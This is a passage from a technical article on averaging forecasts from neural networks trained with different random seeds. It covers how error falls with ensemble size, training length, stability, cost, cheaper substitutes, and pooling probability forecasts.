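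Small differences in the measured errors can change the estimated exponent. Two curves with exponents 0.81 and 1 that agree at 1 and at 60 networks differ by at most 7 per cent of the total fall in error, at about three networks. If each network's forecasts are too high or too low by an amount that is the same on every date, and these amounts are normally distributed across networks, chance could explain this gap. Across random groupings of the same 60 networks, the error for groups of three would then have a standard deviation of about 8.5 per cent of the total fall. If the deviations change from date to date, the standard deviation is smaller, and chance may explain only part of the gap. The exponent is also hard to estimate when the limit $b$ is unknown, because lowering both the limit and the exponent gives a similar curve over the sizes tested.

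Later experiments have found exponents close to 1. Yang and colleagues trained two pools of 20 language models, one with a shared order of training data and one with a separate order for each model. They built ensembles from ten random orderings of the models in each pool. The fitted exponent was close to 1 in both pools. Kim and colleagues also found a rate close to $1/M$.

The choice between the two exponents matters little to a forecaster. With an exponent of 0.81, five runs would achieve 73 per cent of the possible gain and ten would achieve 85 per cent, compared with 80 and 90 per cent under $1/M$.

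### Why an ensemble should train for longer

After $t$ epochs, the mean of $M$ runs has an expected MSE of $A(t) + B(t)/M$. Typically $A$ falls at first as the networks learn the pattern, while $B$ rises as each network fits the noise differently. A single network's error is lowest when $A$ is falling as fast as $B$ is rising. At that point, further training still lowers the error of a 20-run mean, because only a twentieth of the rise in $B$ is added to it.

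For example, suppose a single network has an MSE of $A + B$ and the mean forecast of ten runs has an MSE of $A + B/10$, where $A = 4 + 10/t$, $B = t/10$ and $t$ is in thousands of epochs. A single network has its lowest MSE, 6, at $t = 10$. If ten runs stop there, their mean forecast has an MSE of 5.1. If they continue to $t = 32$, the MSE of their mean falls to 4.6, even though each network's MSE rises to 7.5. An analyst who looked only at the single networks would think they were badly overfitted.

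In practice, the best training time doesn't increase indefinitely. Long training also fits noise in the sample that all the runs share, so $A$ itself usually rises eventually.

Naftaly and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the sunspot data with a learning rate of 0.003. Single networks did best on validation data after 49,000 epochs, and stopping there gave groups of 20 a relative test error of 0.0796. The groups' own validation error was lowest after 90,000 epochs, and stopping there gave 0.0752, 5.5 per cent lower. Both stopping points came from validation data, so this comparison is fairer than the one between test minima, although the test set covers only 35 years.

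The ensemble's error curve was also flatter. Its lowest test error was 0.075, after 132,000 epochs, and stopping 42,000 epochs earlier barely raised it. An analyst therefore only needs to find roughly the right training time.

Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models. The part of the loss that averaging can remove stayed nearly constant for the first 1,000 steps, then grew about tenfold by epoch 40. For ensembles of one to four networks, in six sizes, the best number of epochs grew roughly as $M^{0.27}$, where $M$ is the number of networks, so four networks should train about 45 per cent longer than one. The increase from 49,000 to 90,000 epochs for 20 sunspot networks corresponds to an exponent of about 0.2. Extrapolating either figure to large ensembles would be risky. In Yang and colleagues' theory, the best training time can grow in proportion to the number of networks,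 grow more slowly, or level off, depending on how the signal is spread over the features.

In classification experiments in *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024), ensembles also did better with longer training when the single networks overfitted badly early on. The suggested reason is that averaging suppresses the influence of mislabelled examples. The paper recommends choosing the stopping point by the ensemble's validation score. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) calls this joint early stopping, and credits Sollich and Krogh (1995) with the idea that ensemble members should overfit slightly. If the runs train in parallel, joint stopping requires little more than averaging their validation forecasts after each epoch. Few researchers seem to have compared it with stopping each run separately.

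### What helps one network may not help twenty

The same reasoning applies to every other training choice. A change that lowers $A$ helps a single network and an ensemble equally, but a change that lowers only $B$ barely helps a large ensemble, which has already removed most of $B$. Naftaly and colleagues reported three changes that show the difference. The table gives relative errors on the sunspot test data.

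| Change | Single networks | Groups of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding weight decay | 0.0858 → 0.0833 | 0.0814 → 0.0814 |
| Adding recurrent connections | 0.0764 → 0.0739 | 0.0713 → 0.0706 |
| Using six chosen lags instead of all 12 | 0.0730 → 0.0698 | 0.0700 → 0.0674 |

Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the training error. It lowered the error of single networks by 2.9 per cent but that of the ensemble by only 0.05 per cent. Fitting $A + B/M$ to each pair of figures shows that weight decay cut $B$ from about 0.0046 to 0.0020 but left $A$ at about 0.081, which is why the ensemble gained so little. Choosing better inputs improved the ensemble about 80 per cent as much as it improved single networks, so it must have mainly reduced $A$.

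The learning rate mattered more than any of these. Groups of 20 feedforward networks had a relative error of 0.0868 with a rate of 0.010 and 0.0713 with a rate of 0.001, so averaging 20 networks can't make up for a poorly chosen learning rate.

Large ensembles may still need some regularisation, which restrains overfitting, because it can also reduce the error due to the shared training sample. Kim and colleagues found that 16 epochs with a weight decay of 1.6 worked best for a single language model of 300 million weights. For a very large ensemble, more epochs and less weight decay were better, and lowered the estimated limit of the loss from 3.34 to 3.27. Their rule of thumb was to double the epochs and halve the weight decay that suited a single model, and this worked best at almost every size they tried. The ranking of the settings changed even among ensembles of one to five models, so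 the adjustment is relevant to small ensembles too.

### The 180 networks of N-BEATS

*N-BEATS* (2019) used the median forecast of 180 deep networks and scored an OWA of 0.797 on the M4 competition's 100,000 series, beating the winner's 0.821. The networks were trained with three losses (sMAPE, MASE and a percentage error that divides by the outcome alone) and six input lengths, from two to seven times the forecast horizon. That makes 18 combinations, which would mean ten random starts for each.

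Dropout and a penalty on large weights improved the individual networks but made the ensemble worse, though the paper gives no figures for this. A likely reason is that both methods made the networks more alike without reducing their shared error, and may even have increased it.

The paper reports that using a tenth of the networks worsens OWA by less than 0.5 per cent, but its detailed results vary more. Going from 180 networks to 18 raised OWA by 0.8 per cent for the general-purpose design (from 0.797 to 0.803) and by 0.3 per cent for a design with separate trend and seasonal parts (from 0.798 to 0.800). Eighteen networks were enough to beat the M4 winner with either design.

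These results don't show how many seeds a single design needs, because the members also differed in loss and input length. Suppose the small ensemble had one run of each of the 18 combinations, and the analyst takes the mean of the forecasts. Both ensembles then contain every combination, and the larger one only reduces the seed variance from $V/18$ to $V/180$. Eighteen runs of one combination would also have a seed variance of $V/18$, but would keep all of that combination's own error.

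### Seeds, resampled data and rotating validation sets

An analyst can also train each run on different data, as in bagging, where each network gets its own bootstrap sample. The error of the mean still has the form $A' + B'/M$, but $B'$ is usually larger than $B$ because the runs differ in their data as well as their seeds. This hardly matters in a large ensemble, where bagging has a lower error than averaging over seeds alone only if $A'$ is below $A$. Averaging over bootstrap samples can lower $A'$ by reducing the effect of some quirks of the original sample, but training each network on fewer distinct cases can raise it.

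*Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, describes bagging as potentially inefficient for deep networks because each network misses over a third of the data. Ensembles of deep networks therefore usually vary the seed and train every network on all the data. In image classification, *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that resampling the data contributed much less to the networks' uncertainty than changing the seed did. The slope of a line relating the two contributions was 0.11 with the full CIFAR-10 training set and 0.21 with 5 per cent of it. This finding may not apply to many business series, which have fewer than 150 values, whereas 5 per cent of CIFAR-10 is 2,500 pictures.

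Barrow and Crone (2016), in *Cross-validation aggregation for combining autoregressive neural network forecasts*, tested methods on short series of this kind, the 111 monthly business series of the NN3 forecasting competition, which have 68 to 144 values each. The networks were perceptrons with one to five hidden nodes, and all the methods used the same 50 sets of starting weights. The table gives average errors for forecasts up to 18 months ahead.

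| Method | sMAPE | MASE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best validation run of 50 | 19.10 | 1.32 |
| Mean of the same 50 runs | 17.12 | 1.25 |
| Mean of 50 runs without early stopping | 15.94 | 1.19 |
| Mean of 50 bootstrap runs without early stopping | 15.99 | 1.13 |
| Bootstrap samples, same validation data for all | 15.95 | 1.17 |
| $k$-fold cross-validation splits | 16.34 | 1.20 |
| Random splits into training and validation data | 15.47 | 1.12 |
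| Bootstrap samples, left-out cases as validation data | 15.13 | 1.11 |

The top two rows compare the mean directly with the best validation run, which most studies don't do. Both methods use the same networks and validation data, and the mean's sMAPE was 10 per cent lower. In a separate evaluation, with forecasts up to 12 months ahead from several origins, the average MASE was 1.05 for the mean and 1.15 for the best run, but the two methods' average ranks over the 111 series did not differ significantly. The validation set had only 14 values, so luck must have played a large part in the choice of the best run.

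Leaving out early stopping lowered the ensemble's sMAPE from 17.12 to 15.94. This fits the argument for longer training, but the networks were also trained on the 14 values previously reserved for validation, which is a lot of extra data for such short series. In the 12-month evaluation, the ensembles with and without early stopping had the same average MASE. Leaving it out therefore did no visible harm to these small networks, but it is uncertain whether it helped.

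The effect of bootstrap samples is clearest where neither ensemble used validation data. Each ensemble had 50 networks. Bagging left the sMAPE almost unchanged but lowered the MASE by 5 per cent. In the 12-month evaluation the gap in MASE was wider, at 0.94 with bagging and 1.05 without, but the average ranks were nearly equal (5.02 and 5.05), so most of bagging's advantage must have come from a few difficult series.

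The two methods with the lowest errors gave each network a different validation set. Every observation then helps to fit some networks and to decide when to stop training others, whereas the observations in a fixed validation set are never used for fitting. Both methods also used more networks, because Barrow and Crone trained 50 for each of 2 to 30 splits or samples, but this can't explain much of the gain, since averaging 50 runs already removes 98 per cent of the seed variance.

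Splitting the data $k$ ways also gives each network a different validation set, but these sets shrink as $k$ grows. On the shorter series, the average MASE rose from 0.69 with two parts to 1.01 with 30, when each network had only a few validation values for deciding when to stop training. With random splits, the size of the validation set doesn't depend on the number of splits, and the MASE stayed between 0.69 and 0.70 throughout.

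On short series, it makes sense to vary the validation data as well as the seed. With plenty of data, varying only the seed is simpler and loses little. The seed should control both the starting weights and the order of the training data. Kim and colleagues found that varying either one gave most of the benefit, but if all the runs share one data order, averaging more of them will not remove the effects of that order.

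### Choosing M from a pilot set

A forecaster can train a few runs first and use them to predict how much additional runs would help. The first runs stay in the final ensemble, so their training isn't wasted.

1. Train $K$ pilot runs, say five or ten, for longer than a single network would need. Save the weights at regular intervals, and set aside any run that has plainly failed.
2. At each saved epoch, calculate the validation MSE of the pilot runs' mean forecast, $E_K$. Estimate the seed variance $V$ from the runs' forecasts for the same targets, as described earlier.
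3. Predict the error of a larger ensemble from

$$E_M = E_K - V\left(\frac{1}{K} - \frac{1}{M}\right)$$

4. For the $M$ under consideration, choose the epoch at which $E_M$ is lowest.
5. At that epoch, estimate $A$ as $E_K - V/K$, and choose the smallest $M$ for which $V/M$ is an acceptably small fraction of $A$.

Suppose the mean forecast of five pilot runs has a validation MSE of 0.352, and $V$ is 0.06. Then $A$ is about $0.352 - 0.012 = 0.34$, and averaging 20 runs should give an MSE of about 0.343. To come within 2 per cent of $A$, the forecaster needs $0.06/(0.02 \times 0.34)$, or about nine runs, and to come within 1 per cent, 18. The sunspot networks need eight runs to come within 1 per cent.

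The pilot's estimate of $V$ may be rough. In the worst case, where each run is too high or too low by the same amount on every date, the estimate's standard deviation is 70 per cent of $V$ with five runs and 47 per cent with ten. The estimate is more precise when the deviations change from date to date. If the calculated number of runs is close to a practical limit, it is worth repeating the calculation after a few more runs. When the forecasts are roughly normal, a median needs about 57 per cent more runs than a mean for the same variance. The mode needs at least 30 runs in any case.

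The formula doesn't hold for other measures or for the median. A forecaster can instead train a larger pool of networks, draw many random subsets of each size and plot their average score. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) did this for networks that classify stages of sleep. It drew random ensembles from a pool of 20 networks, 100 at each of seven sizes from 1 to 15, and scored them on validation data. The gains became small beyond about ten networks, so the final ensembles had ten.

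The average score over subsets is a fair guide, but the spread between subsets is misleadingly small because they overlap. Any two sets of 15 drawn from 20 networks share at least ten members. *Knowledge-guided machine learning for disentangling Pacific sea surface temperature variability across timescales* (2025) avoided this problem by comparing pairs of subsets with no members in common, drawn from 100 networks with different random starts. Five networks were enough for stable estimates of the linear responses. Most of the nonlinear responses needed more but settled before 50, the largest size that allows two separate subsets, and some had not settled by 50. Because the number of networks needed depends on the quantity being estimated, the pilot should measure the same quantity that the final forecast will report.

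### What forecasters did in 2025 and 2026

Recent ensembles usually have five to ten members, consistent with the formula. *Enhanced accuracy through ensembling of randomly initialized auto-regressive models for time-dependent PDEs* (2025) used networks to forecast physical systems, such as reacting and diffusing chemicals, by feeding each predicted state back in as the next input. In the chemical example, going from 8 to 16 networks did not substantially improve the forecasts. Across three datasets, the ensemble's mean absolute error was on average 15 per cent lower than the best single network's and 33 per cent lower than the worst's.

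Ten runs can be more than a series needs. In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, averaging ten LSTMs lowered the root mean squared error on the S&P 500 by only 0.16 from an average of 54.06. For the RNN, whose error fell by 0.26, the seed variance is about 1 per cent of the MSE, so averaging two runs would have brought the MSE within about half a per cent of the lowest that averaging more runs could reach. The paper suggests that the networks had all reached similar solutions, or that averaging can do little to improve forecasts of an index so close to a random walk.

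Some forecasters vary more than the random seed. *Beyond Point Forecasts* reports that Mallick and colleagues (2024) also varied the networks' settings, and that Willard and Varadharajan (2025) compared six ways to build ensembles for hydrology. In that comparison, varying the input data and combining different models improved accuracy significantly.

Many researchers train a model from several seeds only to report how much the error varies, as Abeywickrama and colleagues did with five. Averaging the forecasts from those five runs would give most of the reduction in squared error that averaging can achieve, without further training.

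## Does averaging make forecasts steadier, and is it worth the cost?

Averaging can make forecasts steadier as well as more accurate. Klee and Xia (2025) write in *Measuring Time Series Forecast Stability for Demand Planning* that demand planners often prefer consistent forecasts to small gains in accuracy. When forecasts swing between planning cycles even though the inputs have hardly changed, planners have to do a lot of manual work and can stop trusting the model.

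### Three kinds of stability

"Steady" can mean at least three things:

- **Score stability:** repeating the whole procedure with new seeds gives about the same error over the test set.
- **Replicability:** repeating the procedure gives about the same forecast for each series and date.
- **Revision stability:** the forecast for a given date changes little as new data arrive.

Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues (2023), in *On Forecast Stability*, use the word replicability in this sense and call revision stability "vertical stability".

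Replicability depends on the seed variance $V$. Averaging $M$ runs reduces this variance to $V/M$, so the standard deviation of the forecast across repeats falls by a factor of $\sqrt M$. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) defines seed stability through the same variance, and notes that any sensible method should become stable with enough training data, though the rate is generally unknown. Fixing the seed also makes a forecast repeatable if the hardware computes deterministically, but the forecast is just as arbitrary, because another seed would have given a different one.

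Replicable forecasts have stable scores, but, as shown earlier, runs with equal scores can still disagree.

Revisions depend on the data as well as the seeds. Suppose the centre of the runs' forecasts for some date moves by $\Delta c$ when a new observation arrives. Let $\kappa$ be the correlation between a run's deviation from the centre before and after the update. If the seed variance stays the same, the expected squared revision is

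$$(\Delta c)^2 + \frac{2V(1-\kappa)}{M}$$

Averaging shrinks only the second term. The first is the response to new data, and much of it may be justified.

### 1,024 networks for electricity demand

In *N-BEATS neural network for mid-term electricity load forecasting*, Oreshkin, Dudek and colleagues (2020) measured the stability of scores for forecasts of monthly electricity demand in 35 European countries in 2014. They trained 1,024 networks that differed only in their starting weights and order of batches, then formed 100 ensembles, each of 64 different networks drawn from this pool.

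The table shows how much the scores varied, in percentage points. The absolute percentage error ignores the direction of each miss, while misses in opposite directions cancel in the signed error. Oreshkin and colleagues tried two training losses, one based on percentage errors and one on errors in the original units.

| Training loss | Measure | Standard deviation, single networks | Standard deviation, ensembles of 64 | Ratio |
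| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage | Absolute percentage error | 0.2102 | 0.0303 | 6.9 |
| Percentage | Signed percentage error | 0.3873 | 0.0479 | 8.1 |
| Original units | Absolute percentage error | 0.1655 | 0.0216 | 7.7 |
| Original units | Signed percentage error | 0.3454 | 0.0392 | 8.8 |

For independent ensembles, the $\sqrt M$ rule predicts a ratio of 8. These ensembles weren't quite independent, because two sets of 64 drawn from the same 1,024 networks share four members on average. Drawing from a shared pool makes the ensembles' scores vary about 3 per cent less, which raises the expected ratio to 8.3. A standard deviation estimated from 100 ensembles has a standard error of about 7 per cent, so both ratios for the signed error fit the rule.

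The ratio of 6.9 for the absolute error is harder to explain by chance, and the shared pool would push it up rather than down. The more likely reason is that the $\sqrt M$ rule doesn't apply exactly to absolute errors. It applies to forecasts, and so to the signed error, which is the average of the members' signed errors when the ensemble takes a mean.

Suppose the centre misses the outcome by 1 unit and single runs have a standard deviation of 1 around the centre. Some runs then fall on the other side of the outcome, so the standard deviation of their absolute errors is only 0.80. The mean of 64 runs has a standard deviation of 0.125 and almost never crosses the outcome, so its absolute error also has a standard deviation of 0.125. Averaging therefore reduces the standard deviation of the absolute error by a factor of 6.4, even though it reduces that of the forecast by exactly 8, in line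 with the rule.

With the percentage loss, all 100 ensembles had absolute percentage errors between 3.70 and 3.85 per cent, compared with 4.37 per cent for the best competing method. The ranking therefore didn't depend on which networks the ensemble contained. If the scores are roughly normal, two ensembles differ by 0.03 percentage points on average, and two single networks by 0.24.

### A stable average can hide a terrible forecast

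Average error over many series can look stable even when the forecasts for some of those series don't. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* tests 30 seeds on 2,400 monthly and 1,200 quarterly series from the M4 competition. On the quarterly series, the average MASE ranged from 1.078 to 1.089 across seeds. On the monthly series, it was between 0.878 and 0.894 for 29 seeds and 0.907 for the other.

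That last seed had a MASE of 60.4 on one series, while no other seed exceeded 8.5 on any monthly series. This failure added 0.025 to the seed's average, which would otherwise have been about 0.88, in line with the other seeds. The average doesn't show how poor the forecast was for that one series, which matters to anyone responsible for it.

Averaging the 30 forecasts would have kept the MASE on that series at or below 10.2, and the failed run would have had little effect on their median.

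To measure replicability, Klee and Xia trained each model with ten random seeds on daily sales from Walmart (the M5 competition's data) and from Favorita, an Ecuadorian grocery chain. For every product and day, they divided the standard deviation of the ten forecasts by their mean. The table gives the median of these ratios and the value that 10 per cent of them exceeded.

| Model | Walmart, median | Walmart, top 10% above | Favorita, median | Favorita, top 10% above |
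| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepAR | 6.1% | 19.2% | 3.9% | 15.0% |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 4.1% | 15.2% | 5.0% | 14.1% |
| PatchTST | 3.3% | 11.1% | 5.2% | 10.6% |
| TiDE | 3.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% | 7.3% |
| AutoGluon ensemble | 0.0% | 4.8% | 1.1% | 4.3% |

The AutoGluon ensemble combines 12 models, some of which give the same forecast whatever the seed, so its steadiness isn't evidence about seed averaging. Klee and Xia also rounded the forecasts to whole units, which hides small differences for products that sell slowly. Ignoring the rounding, the $\sqrt M$ rule implies that averaging 16 DeepAR runs would reduce DeepAR's 19.2 per cent to 4.8, the same as the ensemble's.

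The steadiest forecast wasn't always the most accurate. On the Favorita data, the individual neural networks and Chronos, a pretrained forecaster, had lower errors than the AutoGluon ensemble.

### Revisions when new data arrive

Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, use a simulation to show how forecast revisions can affect profit. A shop orders stock three periods ahead and can change the order twice, at a rising cost. It uses one of two forecasters that are equally accurate at every stage. One approaches the true value from one side, while the other jumps between too high and too low. The shop's profit was 0.8 to 3.5 per cent higher with the steadier forecaster when it acted on every forecast, but the same with either when it waited for the last forecast before ordering.

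The revision formula shows how much seeds can contribute. Suppose new data move the centre by 2 units and the seed variance is 9.

| Procedure | Expected squared revision | Typical revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain one network with a new seed ($\kappa = 0$) | 4 + 18 = 22 | 4.7 |
| Retrain ten networks with new seeds and average them | 4 + 1.8 = 5.8 | 2.4 |
| Keep one network and only update its inputs ($\kappa = 0.9$) | 4 + 1.8 = 5.8 | 2.4 |

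Keeping the old network reduces revisions as much as averaging ten new ones, and requires no extra computation. But it doesn't make the forecast more accurate, because the network's deviation from the centre stays the same from one update to the next. Averaging removes most of that deviation.

This may help explain the results in Zanotti's *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), which compared ten global models on three datasets, with retraining intervals from one week to a year. For most models, point forecasts from successive dates were as steady or steadier with less frequent retraining. Even with no retraining for a year, the point error rose by less than 5 per cent. Probability forecasts worsened more with old weights. Zanotti suggests retraining every 21 to 30 days for daily data, and waiting up to eight weeks for weekly data.

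Zanotti didn't average over seeds, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from avoiding new random draws. The pattern also doesn't always hold. Van Belle and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Spiliotis and Petropoulos in which less frequent updates made forecasts from LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, slightly less steady. Klee and Xia suggest separating seed effects from data effects in future work. One way would be to train several seeds at every date, estimate $V$ from their disagreement, and subtract the seed term from the squared revisions.

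Other methods reduce the response to the data itself. Godahewa and colleagues blend each new forecast with the previous one for the same date:

$$\text{published forecast} = (1-w)\times\text{new forecast} + w\times\text{previous forecast}$$

Van Belle and colleagues found that giving the previous forecast a weight of $w = 0.25$ cut revisions by 21 per cent on monthly M4 series and 26 per cent on Walmart sales. Their error measure for probability forecasts rose by 0.7 and 0.1 per cent respectively. They also trained networks with a penalty on revisions. When they accepted a 0.5 per cent higher error, the penalty cut revisions by 26 per cent on the M4 series and 60 per cent on the Walmart data.

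Keeping revisions small isn't enough, because never updating a forecast eliminates revisions but can make it less accurate. When Van Belle and colleagues kept the first forecast for each date and never updated it, the error on the M4 series rose by 29 per cent. *Forking-Sequences* (2025) points out that older forecasts are much more uncertain, so newer ones should get more weight in a blend.

### What M runs cost

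A seed ensemble of $M$ runs needs $M$ times the training and $M$ times the computation for every forecast. The training can run in parallel, so an analyst with enough machines needn't wait longer, but the extra computation for forecasting continues for as long as the ensemble is in use. For a perceptron with 71 weights, neither increase matters. On a small device, memory can be the limit. Steinhauser stores TinyCast's weights in one byte each for embedded hardware, and seven copies would take up a megabyte.

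Each additional run takes the same compute to train but, as shown earlier, removes less of the error than the one before. The second run removes half of $V$, and the tenth removes only a ninetieth.

*The cost of ensembling* (Zanotti, 2025) estimated the computing time for ensembles of two to five different models. On Walmart sales, the best single model took 15,417 seconds and had a scaled error of 0.739. Averaging the two most accurate models took 59,846 seconds and gave an error of 0.741. On a smaller set of weekly online sales, averaging two models lowered the error by 5 per cent compared with the best single model, but took 2.3 times as long. Zanotti chose the ensemble members by their accuracy on the test period, which makes the ensembles look better than they should. The accuracy results don't apply to averaging over seeds, but they show that a combination can take almost four times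 as long as the best single model without being more accurate.

The same computation could instead go towards a larger network, more tuning or more frequent retraining. A larger network is probably the better choice when data are plentiful, and several moderately sized ones when data are scarce. A badly chosen setting, such as the learning rate in the sunspot experiments, should be fixed before building an ensemble.

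Tuning with a single seed can favour configurations that suit that seed. This probably happened in the echo state network study, which used seed 42 to search 1,320 configurations. When the chosen configurations were run again with 30 seeds on the same series, seed 42 had the lowest average MASE on the monthly data and tied for the lowest on the quarterly data. Averaging two or three seeds per configuration would reduce this bias, but the same amount of computing would cover fewer configurations.

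Retraining less often looks like the easiest way to save. Four runs retrained every four weeks need about as much training as one run retrained every week. If Zanotti's results hold for the series in question, the longer interval reduces point accuracy only slightly, and averaging four runs removes three quarters of the seed variance. For a retailer with 200,000 products and 5,000 stores, Zanotti estimated the average cost of the ensembles on the Walmart data at about $2.25 million with weekly retraining and about $500,000 with no retraining. However, Zanotti's datasets had no large structural changes. Where patterns shift quickly, retraining on recent data may help more than averaging additional runs.

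### Cheaper substitutes

Several methods imitate an ensemble with less computation. We can see what they miss by splitting a run's deviation from the centre into two parts. One part depends on the region of weights where the run settled, and has variance $U$ across runs. The other comes from the weights' movement within that region late in training, and has variance $W$. The seed variance is $V = U + W$.

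To average checkpoints, the analyst saves the weights at $k$ points late in one training run and averages the forecasts from the saved copies. This takes one training run but $k$ evaluations per forecast. If the copies are far enough apart that their movements are nearly independent, the remaining variance is $U + W/k$. More copies can't reduce $U$, because they all come from the same region of weight space.

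**Averaging weights.** Here the analyst averages the saved weights themselves and keeps one network. Steinhauser did this with TinyCast's last eight checkpoints. Van Belle and colleagues update a running average at every training step:

$$\bar\theta_{\text{new}} = \varphi\,\bar\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\varphi)\,\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the current set of weights. With $\varphi = 0.99$, their setting for the M4 series, the average mostly reflects the last few hundred of 11,500 steps. They report more consistent results between runs, and therefore used one run per setting.

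Weight averaging works when the copies are close enough that the forecast is almost linear in the weights between them. In the earlier network with two weights, the forecast for small inputs was roughly $w_1w_2$ times the input. Two late copies at (0.50, 1.00) and (0.52, 0.98) have products of 0.5000 and 0.5096, which average 0.5048. Averaging the weights gives (0.51, 0.99), with a product of 0.5049. Across separate runs, weight averaging can fail completely, as when (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1) averaged to zero.

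**Distillation.** This method trains one network to imitate an ensemble:

1. Train $M$ runs as usual.
2. Average their forecasts for every training window. Extra windows can help, including artificial ones, because this step needs no outcomes.
3. Train a new network, the student, with these averages as its targets.
4. Keep only the student.

The student has less noise to fit because its targets are much less noisy than real outcomes. But it is still a single run with its own seed, and it imitates the ensemble imperfectly, especially for inputs unlike those in its training windows. In the language-model experiments of Kim and colleagues, a student with an eighth of the ensemble's total weights kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's gain.

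| Method | Training runs | Networks evaluated per forecast | Variance that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One run | 1 | 1 | $U + W$ |
| Mean forecast of $k$ checkpoints | 1 | $k$ | $U + W/k$ |
| Averaged weights of $k$ checkpoints | 1 | 1 | about $U + W/k$ |
| Distillation | $M + 1$ | 1 | $V/M$ plus the student's own error |
| Seed ensemble | $M$ | $M$ | $V/M$ |

Suppose $V = 0.06$, with $U = 0.04$ and $W = 0.02$. Averaging eight checkpoints of one run leaves a variance of 0.0425, and adding more checkpoints from that run cannot bring it below 0.04. Averaging ten separate runs leaves 0.006. A mixture like Suilin's, with three runs and ten checkpoints from each, leaves 0.014. The split between $U$ and $W$ is assumed here, but an analyst can estimate it by comparing how much checkpoints of one run disagree with how much separate runs disagree.

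Weight averaging adds almost no computation and can be part of every run in an ensemble. Distillation suits a forecaster who has enough compute for training but little for producing forecasts. It can't reduce the compute needed for training, because the whole ensemble must be trained first.

### Large pretrained models

Everyone who downloads a pretrained forecaster such as Chronos gets the same weights, so Klee and Xia list Chronos among the models whose output doesn't depend on a seed. Its forecasts are perfectly replicable, but the developers still trained it from a seed, and every user's forecast includes that seed's deviation from the centre of the forecasts different seeds would produce. Users can't average this deviation away unless the developers release several copies trained from different seeds.

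The small spread in TinyCast's scores between seeds suggests that a developer would gain little in average score from choosing among copies. Removing the component that detects seasonal periods had a larger effect, worsening the score by 0.0071, about eight times the spread across three seeds. The spread of scores doesn't show how much averaging would help, so the developer would have to compare the copies' forecasts for the same targets. If the variance between those forecasts, $V$, is 1 per cent of the MSE, averaging ten copies can lower the MSE by only 0.9 per cent, which would rarely justify ten times the pretraining.

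A user can instead fine-tune one pretrained model several times on local data and average the copies' forecasts. This reduces the variation due to fine-tuning, but all the copies inherit the same chance error from pretraining, so the spread between them understates how much the forecast depends on chance. Combining different pretrained models avoids this problem and may also reduce bias, since their forecasts need not be centred on the same value.

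Some developers of large weather models still train several copies. In *Huge Ensembles* (2025), Mahesh and colleagues trained 29 copies of one network from different random starts and ran each from 256 slightly different states of the atmosphere, which gave 7,424 forecasts. Google DeepMind's 2025 weather model, FGN, uses four separately trained networks. These developers want the range of possible weather as well as a better average forecast, and a single network can't show how much of that range comes from uncertainty about its own weights.

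## How are probability forecasts from several runs combined?

Many neural forecasters output a probability distribution for each future value instead of a single number. A shop can use this to estimate how much stock would cover demand on 95 per cent of days. A network may give the distribution as parameters (such as the mean and standard deviation of a normal curve), quantiles, probabilities for a row of bins, or random samples. Distributions from several runs can be averaged in more than one way, and the choice affects how wide the combined forecast is.

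### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

Let $F_m(z)$ be the probability that run $m$ gives to an outcome of at most $z$. Let $Q_m(p)$ be its quantile at level $p$, the value that the outcome stays below with probability $p$. The linear pool averages the probabilities, and quantile averaging averages the quantiles level by level:

$$\bar F(z) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} F_m(z), \qquad \bar Q(p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} Q_m(p)$$

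Averaging the networks' raw outputs gives either the linear pool or the quantile average, depending on the form of the outputs, so an analyst may choose between them without noticing. Schulz, Köhler and Lerch point out in *Aggregating Distribution Forecasts from Deep Ensembles* (2026) that averaging the means and standard deviations of normal forecasts is the same as quantile averaging, but averaging bin probabilities gives the linear pool. With samples, putting all the runs' samples into one set gives the linear pool, while sorting each run's samples and averaging those of equal rank gives the quantile average.

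Suppose one run forecasts a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, and another forecasts one with mean 1 and the same variance. Quantile averaging gives a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and its central 90 per cent interval runs from −1.64 to 1.64. The linear pool also has mean 0, but its variance is 2 and its interval runs from −2.28 to 2.28. Its density has one broad, flat-topped peak, but would have two peaks if the runs' means were further apart.

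The pool's variance follows from how one would sample from it, by picking a run at random and drawing from that run's distribution. If run $m$ has mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$, the expected square of such a draw is the average of $\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2$. Subtracting the square of the overall mean $\bar\mu$ leaves

$$\text{Var}(\text{pool}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2$$

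The pool's variance is the average variance of the runs plus the variance between their means, which is 1 + 1 in the example.

To sample from the quantile average, one draws a single random level $p$ and averages every run's quantile at that level. The standard deviation of the result can't exceed the average of the runs' standard deviations, so disagreement about the mean never widens the forecast. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* also concludes that the quantile average has the same mean as the probability average but a lower variance.

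Quantile averaging is also called Vincentization, after the biologist Vincent, who used it in 1912. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) notes that simple versions of it have won several distributional forecasting competitions. The pool is still more common in forecasting generally, but getting quantiles from it takes an extra step. For electricity prices, *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models* (2025) solves $\bar F(z) = p$ numerically, starting the search from the averaged quantiles.

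### Calibration, sharpness and the CRPS

A forecaster is calibrated if outcomes fall below its 10 per cent quantile 10 per cent of the time, below its median half the time, and so on. One check is to compute $F(y)$, the probability the forecast gave to values up to the outcome $y$. For a calibrated forecaster, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) uses that variance to define dispersion. If the variance is above 1/12, too many outcomes land in the tails, so the forecasts are too narrow, or overconfident. If it is below 1/12, the forecasts are too wide.

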